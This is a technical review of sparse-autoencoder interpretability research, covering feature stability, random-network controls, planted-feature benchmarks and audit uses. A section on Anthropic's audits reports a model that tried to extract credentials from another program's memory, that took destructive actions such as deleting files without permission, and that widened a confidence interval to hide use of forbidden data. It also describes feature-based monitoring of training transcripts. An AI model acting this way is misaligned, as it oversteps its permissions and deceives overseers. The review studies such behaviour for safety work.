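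Longer training makes features more stable, but only up to a point. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

Ghosh and colleagues found that dictionaries need much less training data to reconstruct activations well than to learn reproducible features. They compared dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference trained on 500 million. For a version of the top-k rule on Gemma-2-2B, the dictionaries trained on 5 million preserved nearly as much of the model's ability to predict text as the reference did, with an average gap of 0.7 percentage points. But only 2% of the features in one such dictionary matched the reference at the 0.7 threshold. The share rose to 17% with 25 million activations and 29% with 50 million.

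These figures may overstate how well features would survive a change of seed. In two of the paper's three examples of matched features, the feature has the same position in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely by chance among thousands of features, so the SAEs probably started from the same initial weights.

Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the SAEs in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. They suspect that this inflated the agreement other researchers found between dictionaries for neighbouring layers.

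### Dictionaries of different sizes

Retraining an SAE with more features changes the dictionary's size as well as the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether an SAE of any size gives a complete list of indivisible features. They first tested completeness by "stitching", or inserting features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some of these could replace similar features in the smaller SAE. Others improved its reconstructions when added, so the smaller SAE had been missing information.

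Leask and colleagues then tested whether the larger dictionary's features are indivisible by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the first one's directions. The meta-SAE often split a feature into a combination of features like those in a smaller dictionary. For example, a feature for golden retrievers might split into directions for dogs and for yellow fur. They conclude that researchers should either look for indivisible units another way or choose whichever dictionary size suits their task.

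The stitching result fits Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's theory of atomic features, in which a small dictionary recovers only the most common atoms. The meta-SAE result is harder to reconcile with the theory but doesn't refute it. Two atoms can have similar directions because the network treats them in similar ways, and a method that looks for shared parts may then find some even if the network never combines those parts.

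Features can also be stable across seeds but not across dictionary sizes, or the reverse. *Beyond SAEs* describes a training method that gives more consistent features across seeds than standard SAEs do. On an image model, its smaller dictionary had one feature for golden retrievers. In a dictionary four times as large, six features corresponded to it, including ones for fur, tails and puppies. Two standard SAEs had nearly the same retriever feature at both sizes. This example was selected, but in all four models tested, the new method's features were more likely than those of standard SAEs to have several counterparts in the larger dictionary. A feature's return at a different dictionary size is therefore not a reliable sign that it will return with a new seed.

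### Attempts to raise stability

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on large weights to the training loss. They kept every decoder direction at length one, so the penalty shrank only the encoder's weights. Across three seeds on a small model, Pythia-70M, the share of working features that met Paulo and Belrose's strict rule rose from under 2% to about 35%.

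However, only 1,699 of the 16,384 features still worked in the version Jedryszek and Crook used for steering. The number of shared features still rose, from about 330 (2% of 16,384) to about 590 (35% of 1,699), so the smaller total doesn't fully explain the higher percentage. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features would have learned much the same ones, but they didn't test this.

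Steering also seemed to improve. A language model judged 13.0% of the attempts successful with the penalty and 6.3% without it. But these rates include only features with a valid automated description. All 300 sampled features had one without the penalty, compared with only 185 with it. If the other 115 count as failures, the success rate with the penalty is 8%, and most of the gain disappears.

*Beyond SAEs* changes how the SAE computes its activations. A standard encoder computes them in one step, which may not give the best activations for the current dictionary. The new method searches for the best sparse activations for each input separately, then updates the directions. It also penalises features that are active together and point in similar directions. The researchers trained it with three seeds in each of 36 settings, using two image models and two small language models. Matched directions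 had an average similarity of 0.84, which was 17.6% above the average for six kinds of SAE but only 1.9% above the best of them. The consistency of the activations was 13.3% above that of the best SAE. Training requires more computation because of the search, and the researchers haven't tried the method on models with billions of parameters.

A dictionary can get a high consistency score by learning the same easy directions repeatedly. In one comparison on an image model, removing the penalty for similar directions raised the score from 0.78 to 0.85, but the dictionary then contained 5,564 duplicates.

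A third approach combines several dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from different seeds, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had fewer unstable features. During the extra training, though, some features drifted towards directions that reappear less often, which suggests that those directions are useful for reconstruction.

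### When a feature doesn't return

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that researchers should routinely measure consistency and try to improve it. Otherwise researchers will struggle to build on earlier results, because a feature that one team studies may have no counterpart in another team's dictionary. Their measure pairs the features of two dictionaries and averages the similarity within pairs. With suitable training choices, top-k SAEs on a language model reached 0.80, so high instability isn't inevitable. Features with more similar directions also had more similar descriptions.

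Song and colleagues also found that on artificial data, more consistent dictionaries were closer to the true one. *Beyond SAEs* reports the same, with a correlation of 0.90 between the consistency of the directions and the recovery of the true ones. In both cases the researchers built the data from a fixed set of directions, and language models may not work that way. A topic model can also give the same wrong answer in every run, and so could an SAE if its sparsity rule always leads to the same mistake.

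A feature's failure to return after retraining is weaker evidence of error than a gene hit's failure to replicate. If a hit fails in a second cohort, the first result was probably due to chance or to something peculiar about the first cohort. But a feature is a saved direction, so anyone can ablate it in the same network on the same prompts and get the same effect, whether or not another SAE would have found it.

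If the network's output is the first number in the earlier activation (1, 1, 1), ablating the first axis lowers the output by 1. Ablating r₁ or r₂ lowers it by 2/3, and ablating r₃ raises it by 1/3. All four results are correct and exactly repeatable, even though the two dictionaries share no features. But the researcher can't say that r₁ is *the* feature responsible for the output, because the other dictionary splits the output differently among its features.

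In both dictionaries, ablating all three features at once changes the activation to (0, 0, 0) and lowers the output by 1. So when unstable features share a subspace, the effect of the whole group may replicate even if no single feature does. Researchers could test this by ablating corresponding groups in several dictionaries.

Instability weakens other claims more. If about a third of a dictionary's features appear in none of eight others, failing to find a feature for a concept is poor evidence that the network doesn't represent it. The number of features for a concept is also hard to interpret if it changes with the seed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends that researchers report stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss, and present their features as one valid approximate decomposition, not as the network's true features.

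Stability is still useful for deciding which features to study, because stable features mattered more on average in the removal test and had more accurate descriptions. Retraining an SAE takes far more compute than rerunning a prompt, but a few seeds are usually enough to distinguish features that almost always return from those that rarely do. If a researcher retrains the SAE three times and keeps the features that return at least twice, a feature with a reappearance rate of 0.95 would be kept 99.3% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.05 would be kept 0.7% of the time.

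## Tests on random networks and planted features

A feature can reappear in every retrained SAE and still reflect nothing the network learned, because each SAE could pick up the same pattern in the text. Geneticists have outside information that helps with this kind of problem, since they can read a gene's sequence and its place on a chromosome without running a screen.

Researchers can read every weight and activation of a language model, but these numbers don't show where one feature ends and another begins. In the first section's toy example, one activation could be split into features in two equally exact ways. Someone who says that a network has a feature for jazz is therefore claiming both that a certain direction is a unit of the network and that this unit represents jazz. For a gene, usually only the second kind of claim, about what the unit does, is in doubt.

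Researchers can still test their methods on cases where they know the answer, either because there is nothing to find or because they planted the features themselves. Genetic screens rely on similar checks.

### How genetic screens calibrate themselves

A CRISPR screen includes guides that should have no effect, to measure how much growth varies when no gene of interest is missing. The simplest are non-targeting guides, which match nothing in the genome. But with these guides the enzyme never cuts, so the cell never has to repair its DNA. *Designing custom CRISPR libraries for hypothesis-driven drug target discovery* suggests combining them, where possible, with guides that cut between genes.

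The choice of control affects a screen's results. *Genome-scale measurement of off-target activity using Cas9 toxicity in high-throughput screens* reports that guides cutting harmless stretches of DNA slowed growth more than non-targeting guides in every growth screen. In a screen for genes that affect ricin poisoning, using non-targeting guides as controls underestimated the background noise. *Modeling CRISPR-Cas13d on-target and off-target effects using machine learning approaches* compares controls for a related enzyme. Using non-targeting guides gave the most correct hits but also many false ones, while using guides against genes that cells don't need gave far fewer false hits.

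The best control also depends on the experiment. *Multicenter integrated analysis of noncoding CRISPRi screens* found no significant difference between the two types of guide in screens that block genes without cutting DNA and measure gene expression instead of growth.

Screens also need positive controls, which are genes whose loss should have an effect. *Designing libraries for pooled CRISPR functional screens of long noncoding RNAs* gives the example of ribosomal protein genes, which cells need in order to grow. If guides against these genes don't disappear from the culture, the screen hasn't worked.

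Hart, Brown and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring error rates in genomic perturbation screens*, compiled standard lists of both kinds of control. At the time, screens varied widely in quality and their false-discovery rates were unclear, as Evers, Bernards and Beijersbergen (2014) explained in a commentary, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*. Hart and colleagues started from RNA interference screens of human cell lines. RNA interference is an older method that reduces a gene's activity without disabling it. In half of the data, they looked for genes whose suppression consistently slowed growth, and kept the 148 that were also steadily active across many tissues and cell lines. For the opposite list, they took 927 genes that were almost inactive in at least 15 of 16 tissues and 16 of 17 cell lines, since a cell is unlikely to need a gene it doesn't use.

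They trained a classifier on half of each list and used the other half to score 68 screens. Precision is the share of a screen's hits that are correct, recall is the share of essential genes that it finds, and the F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A screen that picked out 60 of 74 essential genes and 15 nonessential ones would have a precision of 80%, a recall of 81% and an F1 of 0.81. Of the 68 screens, 48 had an F1 of at least 0.75. Hart and colleagues also estimated the false-discovery rate of the best 36 screens. They got 13.8% by counting errors against the lists, and a simulation of how new hits accumulate over repeated screens fitted best at 15%. In *BAGEL*, Hart and Moffat (2016) used such lists to identify about 2,000 genes that affect growth, at a false-discovery rate of 5%.

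These lists aren't perfect ground truth. The essential genes come partly from screens, and Hart and colleagues concede that no one can prove a gene unnecessary in every context. *Z-scores outperform similar methods for analyzing CRISPR paralog synthetic lethality screens* reports that geneticists have no such list for pairs of genes that cells can't lose together. It instead checks whether cells use both genes, and for 32 of the 34 top pairs, over 80% of cell lines did. Geneticists can use physical measurements like this one, which don't depend on the screen. SAE researchers have no instrument that locates features independently of a method for finding them.

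### SAEs trained on random networks

A network with random weights can serve as a negative control because it has the same architecture as a trained network and can process the same text, but hasn't learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on several versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The versions differ in their weights or token embeddings, the vectors a model first uses to represent each token.

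| Version of the model | Readability of features (largest model) | Range of tokens per feature |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | High | Widens in later layers |
| Random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones | Similar to trained | Usually narrow |
| The same, but with the trained token embeddings | Similar to trained | Usually narrow |
| The original model before training | Similar to trained | Usually narrow |
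| Trained weights, but a new random embedding each time a token occurs | Near chance | Wide |

Heap and colleagues had a language model describe 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE, then scored the descriptions mainly by fuzzing. The scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped in the largest model, but the randomised versions scored noticeably lower in the smallest models. This fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

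The control in the last row of the table resembles a non-targeting guide, because it removes too much. A researcher who used only this control would have concluded that readability distinguishes real features from artefacts. The random-weight controls are more like guides that cut at harmless sites, and readability mostly fails to make that distinction when tested against them in large models.

Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how a feature's activation is spread over tokens, and found a difference between random and trained networks. A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one whose activation is spread equally over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Features from random networks were mostly active on one or a few tokens. Descriptions of such features, such as "the word *river*", are easy to write and score, so a dictionary full of these features can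 do well on readability. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, where researchers expect more abstract features.

Heap and colleagues themselves offer a partial defence of these SAEs. Suppose the input to a random network is already a sparse sum of directions, x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ. If the network multiplies x by a table of random weights R, the result is

Rx = z₁(Rd₁) + z₂(Rd₂) + … + zₘ(Rdₘ)

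The directions have changed, but the activations z are the same. An SAE that recovers them has correctly described its input. In small experiments, random networks with a nonlinear step seemed to make their inputs even sparser. Heap and colleagues don't settle which effect explains their results.

A readable feature in a random network can therefore be valid, but its readability is not evidence that the network learned something. This distinction doesn't matter when the SAE is only a tool for reading data.

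### The dead-salmon test

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found that standard analyses reported brain activity related to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from this experiment and proposes a general test against random networks. The researcher chooses a score T, such as the average readability of a dictionary, and computes it for the real network. They then randomise the network B times, repeat the whole analysis each time, and calculate

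p = (1 + number of random networks with a score of at least T) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If one of the 20 matches the real network, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095.

The paper demonstrates the test on probes rather than SAEs. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised versions of the model. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers did. The other layers also contain this information, but so do the token embeddings, and random layers preserve it.

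A third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time the random networks kept the trained embeddings, which alone explained about 45% of the variation. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network. Trained layers did clearly better by that point, so they probably add some geographic information to what the embeddings supply.

In all three tasks, random networks provide a much better baseline than guessing, and the same is likely true for SAEs. The test would take more computation for SAEs because it would require training a new one on each random network. The paper also suggests less demanding controls, such as applying a random rotation to the activations at one layer. That control wouldn't help if the SAE were retrained, because rotating the dictionary's directions along with the activations leaves every reconstruction error and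 feature activation unchanged. The control could therefore score as well as the real network.

Passing the test is also weak evidence about any single feature. A dictionary could beat every random network because a tenth of its features are abstract, even if the rest track single tokens. The paper calls the comparison with random networks a low bar. It doesn't require such tests for exploratory work, where the aim is to find hypotheses.

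### Partly random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised part of the SAE instead. They used Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, with dictionaries of 73,728 and 131,072 features. They compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

- Frozen decoder: the feature directions stay at their random starting values while the encoder trains.
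- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder's weights stay random, while the activation thresholds and the feature directions train.

The headline results were close:

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Partly random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
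| Probing with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Interpretability here means accuracy on the detection test, where guessing would score 0.5. In the causal-editing test, the experimenter copies some feature activations from one name to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing its other answers about the city, such as that people there speak French.

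The closest matches mostly come from the soft-frozen decoder, whose directions are only partly random. A direction at the 0.8 limit has the form 0.8r + 0.6u, where r is the random starting direction and u can be any direction perpendicular to r. Training sets u, so 36% of the direction's squared length can be learned.

The fully frozen baselines did worse. With the JumpReLU rule, the frozen decoder explained 58% of the variance and the frozen encoder 60%, compared with 85% for the ordinary SAE. On causal editing, the fully frozen baselines scored 0.57 to 0.63. That score averages how well an edit changes the chosen fact and how well it preserves the others, so an edit that did nothing would get about 0.5. The baselines' gains over that level were roughly 30% to 60% of the ordinary SAE's gain.

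Interpretability and probing scores depend only on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. Random decoder directions therefore needn't lower either score much as long as the encoder can still learn. The frozen encoder is a harder test of both measures. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 on interpretability, so this measure detects random activation patterns. Probing is less sensitive, and in one comparison the frozen encoder scored 0.65, while the ordinary SAE and the frozen decoder both scored 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of random features, a few will match almost any concept by chance.

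The experiment shows that good scores on these tests don't establish that an SAE has learned the right directions. Trained SAEs may still be better than random ones, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict against SAEs.

### Planted features

Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from a known dictionary of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. Each activation was a sum of about 20 of these directions, with nothing else added. Every SAE had the right number of features and the right average number of active features, which no one can ensure with a real model.

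They tested the top-k rule, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens instead of a fixed number for each token. A Matryoshka SAE must also rebuild activations using only the first part of its feature list, which encourages it to put general features first.

When all the directions were equally common, the top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a feature with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The top-k SAE's success is a positive control because it shows that the data contained enough information to recover the directions. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the top-k SAE's strict limit on each activation leaves less room for alternative solutions.

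In a more realistic version, some directions were active on about 1 in 16 activations and others on only about 3 in a million. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but the top-k SAE recovered 43% of the directions and the others only 7% to 9%. They mainly found the most common ones, which is roughly what Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's recovery principle predicts.

These percentages may not carry over to language models, because so many directions in 100 dimensions interfere heavily with each other. If k random directions are active in n dimensions, each with strength one, the apparent strength of each includes noise from the others, with a standard deviation of about √((k − 1)/n). This is 0.44 for 20 directions in 100 dimensions, and would be about 0.26 for 160 features in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions.

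*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses artificial data with less interference (about 0.21 by the same formula) and more structure. The data has 16,384 features, each a direction in 768 dimensions, and an average of 34 are active at once. 10,880 of the features belong to trees in which a child can be active only when its parent is, and siblings are never active together. Some features also tend to occur together. The SAEs have only 4,096 features, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that real SAEs are also smaller than the true dictionary.

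Each SAE feature served as a detector for the true direction it most resembled. The best design, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression probes trained on the correct labels reached 0.974, so the information was available in the activations. Kantamneni and colleagues found the same gap between SAEs and probes in real language models.

A design based on matching pursuit was best at reconstruction but poor at recovering the planted features. It picks the feature that best fits the activation, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats the process on what remains. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions so that the feature directions overlapped more, this design explained more of the variance but recovered the planted features less well. It was apparently using the overlaps to fit the activations with the wrong features. In a real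 model, an experimenter would have seen only the improvement in reconstruction.

### Testing the benchmarks on a perfect dictionary

If researchers know the right dictionary, they can also check whether a benchmark scores it above others. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) did this for several tests in SAEBench, a widely used collection. It used the SynthSAEBench data and 35 trained SAEs of five designs. It also included a perfect "oracle", whose features are the 4,096 most common true ones with exactly the right activations, and three deliberately damaged SAEs. Two had random weights, and the third had its decoder directions shuffled among its features.

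Sparse probing uses a few features to predict a label. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) ablates the features that matter most to a classifier for one class, such as nurses, and checks whether that classifier loses more accuracy than classifiers for related classes. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men. It then ablates the features linked to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

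Chanin compared each score with how closely the SAE's directions matched the true ones. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the score and the true measure put the SAEs in the same order. The last column is a negative control that uses features so rare that the SAE isn't expected to learn them.

| Test | Features the SAE should have | Features it shouldn't have |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with 4 features | 0.76 | 0.23 |
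| TPP, ablating 10 features | −0.03 | 0.42 |
| TPP, ablating 500 features | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| SCR, ablating 10 features | 0.65 | not tested |
| SCR, ablating 500 features | −0.64 | not tested |

Sparse probing did best. Its main weakness was that with 16 features, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 at detecting single planted features, so the test couldn't separate good SAEs from nearly perfect ones. TPP scores tracked SAE quality more closely on features the SAEs shouldn't have than on features they should have. SCR looked reasonable with 10 features ablated, but even then it ranked the perfect oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

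When SCR ablated 500 features, better SAEs tended to get worse scores. A likely reason is that a perfect dictionary needs only one feature for a planted concept, so the other 499 ablations remove unrelated information. A worse dictionary might spread the concept over many features and benefit from the extra ablations.

Even sparse probing can't detect a shuffled decoder, because shuffling doesn't change when any feature is active. Chanin's measure of how well the directions match can't detect the shuffle either, because it pairs directions in whatever order fits best. Yet steering with a feature from the shuffled SAE would usually add the direction of some other feature. This limitation of probing also explains how it can rank ordinary SAEs well on artificial data but fail to detect Korznikov and colleagues' random decoders.

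Chanin also examined the benchmarks on Gemma-2-2B, where the true features are unknown. With 500 features ablated, both SCR and TPP scores fell as SAEs trained for longer, which would imply that training makes SAEs worse. TPP was also very noisy. With 50 features ablated, scores from runs on two different SAEs had to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be reliable, and the average score was only 0.094. The most reliable quality test was a version of sparse probing based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks, which needed a difference of only 0.008 when it used five features.

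Chanin then compared four similar Matryoshka SAEs, each trained from three seeds. The differences between designs were distinguishable from chance on only 7 of 34 scores, four of which measured reconstruction. On many of the others, a different design scored best for each seed. Someone who trains each design once and reports the best score could therefore easily be reporting the effect of the seed.

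The comparison with known features couldn't include automated interpretability scores or the causal-editing test. Automated interpretability requires text that a language model can describe, and causal editing requires a real model whose answers can change, but the planted directions have neither. So this kind of data can't validate the measures closest to what people want from SAEs, namely readable features and control over the output.

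### What artificial data assume

All of these planted features are fixed directions, and every artificial activation is a sparse sum of them. SAEs are designed around the same assumption, so perfect performance on such data would show only that an SAE can find sparse linear features where they exist.

Failing a test with planted features is more informative than passing one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test and argue that an SAE that fails when its assumptions hold is very unlikely to work on a real language model. This is a good argument provided that the artificial data aren't harder than real activations in some other way. But no one knows how many features a language model has, how much they overlap or how often they occur together, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to guess. They acknowledge this and warn that real networks may have properties no one has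 thought to include.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data reproduce several patterns from real models, including the weak probing results and the mismatch between reconstruction and feature quality. This makes their guesses about structure more plausible, but data with a different structure might reproduce the same patterns. They also conclude that the bottleneck is in the SAEs and their training, not in the assumption of linear features. Their results support the claim that SAEs and their training are a problem, but can't rule out that the linear assumption is also a problem in real models, because the artificial data contain no case where it is false.

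A network might represent the twelve months as points around a circle in two dimensions. A dictionary with one direction per month could rebuild each point with one active feature. Another with four directions, (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), could rebuild each point with at most two. The choice between them would depend on the sparsity rule and the size of the dictionary. Neither would be the true list of directions, because the network's unit would be the circle, so a score for recovering the true directions would be meaningless.

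Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest building artificial datasets under rival assumptions, including curved features like this circle, and checking on which dataset SAEs behave most like they do on language models. This would at least test the assumption instead of building it in. Hart and colleagues' lists have a different advantage, which is that they consist of real genes in real cells. The nearest equivalent for SAEs is to train a known behaviour into a real language model and see whether someone who doesn't know about it can find it.

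## Results from model audits and scientific data

When researchers train a behaviour into a language model, an auditor has something definite to find. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used such a benchmark in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. The agents did better with natural language autoencoders than with baseline tools, and they could succeed without access to the model's training data. Unlike an SAE, a natural language autoencoder uses one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description.

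The test would suit SAEs equally well, because it scores the investigator's answer and doesn't depend on which directions are the network's true features. Researchers must compare the results with baselines, since a good investigator might find the behaviour by talking to the model alone. When nobody planted the behaviour, there is no known answer to check against, so researchers have to test their explanations by intervening in the network.

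### A rhyme chosen in advance

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The team expected the model to improvise, looking for a word that fit both the rhyme and the meaning only when it reached the end of the line.

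To trace the computation, they replaced the model's MLPs with the 30 million features of a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the SAE. They then calculated how strongly these features promoted one another and the final word.

The result contradicted their expectation. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the rhyming sound promoted these two, which in turn promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line. But the transcoder only approximates the model, so the team tested this account by editing the original model:

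| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" and add a "green" feature from another poem, at one token at a time | The final word was affected only when the edit was at the line break |
| Suppress "rabbit" at the line break | The words in the middle of the line changed to lead up to "habit" |
| Inject "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems | The line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases |

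The first test has a good control, which is the same edit at other places in the same poem. If adding "green" simply made the model more likely to write that word, the edit should also have worked at other tokens.

If the team tried both words in every poem, 70% is 35 of 50 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 81%. That interval is wide, but few ordinary couplets would end in either word. The injections also overrode the rhyme. For example, after a first line ending in "light", the model ended the second with "green". The injections therefore show that activity at the line break can determine the last word, while the suppression tests are better evidence that it normally does. One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal as well as the word.

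Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and grouped their features before measuring the effects of the edits, so they couldn't adjust the interpretation to fit the results. They also warn that some agreement between predicted and measured effects is automatic. Their method holds activations at the edited values up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer always match the prediction. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

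The case is less informative about how often the model plans. The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features. Their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of all the prompts they tried, and the paper presents the successes.

Later work tested for planning without using a dictionary. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering with the difference between two average activations could change the rhyme in 23 open-weight models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. This suggests that once a dictionary has led someone to a hypothesis, a simpler method may be enough to test it.

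*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard, under which a model counts as planning only if the same representation causes both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. On rhyming couplets, models often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead. Lindsey and colleagues' second test provides the kind of evidence this definition requires, because suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words before it.

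### Addition in a list of references

Another of Lindsey and colleagues' features is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, as in 36 + 59. It was also active in texts that contain no written sum, including a table of astronomical measurements and a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. In the reference, the feature was active where the model had to predict the volume's year, which is 1959 + 36 = 1995 because the journal's first volume appeared in 1960.

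When the team replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, because 9 + 9 = 18. Damage to the network might also have changed the year, but it would have produced a final 8 only about one time in nine, since there are nine digits other than 5. Tests with other pairs of digits would make a lucky match much less likely.

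The texts that activate this feature most strongly include citations, financial tables and star measurements. These all involve arithmetic but otherwise seem to have little in common, so someone who judged the feature as a topic might well have rejected it.

### Features in Anthropic's audits

The *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* lists SAE features among the practical tools Anthropic used to investigate the model's behaviour. The later system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes in more detail how Anthropic identified features for concepts chosen in advance, such as deception and distress, and added others that stood out in individual transcripts. Der, Kamath and Thompson, in *Anthropic Fellows Program*, describe the usual order of work as finding a worrying transcript first and then looking for important features active in it.

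Anthropic also used the features to monitor transcripts from training. The system flagged a transcript if any feature's highest activation was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. This rule would flag about 1% of ordinary transcripts with one feature, but about 63% with 100 independent features. A pipeline using Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed those in which, for example, the model was only reading about the concept. People reviewed the most concerning groups.

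In one episode, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit a signed code change, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it. It searched the computer for them and eventually tried to extract them from another program's memory. A feature for unsafe or risky code was most active when the model suggested tools for this extraction.

Moderately amplifying this feature strongly reduced the searching, often because the model stopped and refused. Suppressing the feature also reduced the searching, but then the model pursued the task by ordinary means without considering the memory search. In some other settings, moderate amplification made a misaligned action more common, while stronger amplification made it rarer. A test at a single strength could therefore have been misleading about what the feature does.

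Anthropic sampled repeated continuations of the transcript at each strength and calculated 95% confidence intervals, but these cover only this one transcript.

Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and a negative attitude towards it, and that the attitude leads to refusal when the feature is strong enough. As evidence, it reports that the ten emotion directions most similar to the feature all represent negative emotions. But the top three have a cosine similarity of only 0.13 with the feature, so each accounts for less than 2% of its squared length. A better test would remove the part of the feature that overlaps with these emotion directions, steer with the rest, and check whether the refusals disappear.

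In a larger experiment on destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, Anthropic cut transcripts off just before the action and sampled new continuations. It steered the model with many SAE features and with directions for emotions and personality traits, derived by comparing activations on contrasting texts. It reports reliable effects for three groups, all made up of emotion and personality directions. Directions for peaceful and relaxed emotions made destructive actions more common, while those for frustration and paranoia, and for traits such as caution and perfectionism, made them less common. The same pattern appeared in transcripts without steering, so the observational and interventional evidence agreed here.

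Anthropic measured these effects by subtracting the result of negative steering from the result of positive steering. This is a useful control because it cancels out any disturbance that both cause equally, but it could also hide an effect like that of the risky-code feature, which reduced the credential search when steered in either direction.

SAE features were less helpful for explaining how training had changed the model. Searching the training data for key phrases explained some of the changes in behaviour. The features' causal effects often changed during training, and Anthropic found no clear relationship between a feature's effect on behaviour and the change in its activation. Researchers therefore need to recheck a steering result from one version of a model on the next, even if the feature is active on the same texts.

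Some of the card's interpretations depend only on which features were active. In one case, the model was told not to read certain database records, but an overly broad search returned the answer to its task. It submitted this answer and widened the confidence interval to look less suspicious. No concerning features were active when it wrote the search, which Anthropic took as a sign that the search was an accident. It may have been, but the lack of active features is weak evidence, because a dictionary can lack a feature for something the network represents. Features related to cheating became strongly active once the answer appeared. This is consistent with what the model did next, but activity alone can't show that the features caused it.

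Anthropic's interpretability team has since put less emphasis on decomposing whole models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team now focuses more on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words. This makes finding the one right dictionary less important. A feature can be useful for monitoring if it reliably picks out worrying transcripts, even if another dictionary would divide the same activations differently.

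### Headlines and political speeches

Studies of readers or politicians use the network only as a measuring instrument. The example about headlines in Peng and colleagues comes from Movva and colleagues (2025), who turned SAE features that predicted engagement into written hypotheses. They did the same with features that predicted partisanship in speeches to the US Congress.

A test of such a hypothesis has to use the feature's description, since that is what the researcher will report. Suppose a feature is active on 10% of headlines, and 6% of readers click on those, compared with 4% for the rest. Its description also fits 10% of headlines, but only half of these activate the feature. If the description predicts clicks only through this overlap, 5% of readers will click on headlines that fit it and about 4.1% on the others. The difference is 0.9 percentage points instead of 2, so a feature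 that predicts clicks well can still lead to a much weaker hypothesis.

The researcher should measure this difference on texts that were not used to choose the features, and correct for the number of hypotheses. These texts should also be independent of the ones used to choose the features. For example, the dictionary for Congress has a feature for people named Katie or Kathryn. If this feature predicted a speaker's party, the reason might be that one politician often thanked an assistant called Katie. New speeches by the same politician would repeat the pattern, so it would be better to hold out all of that politician's speeches.

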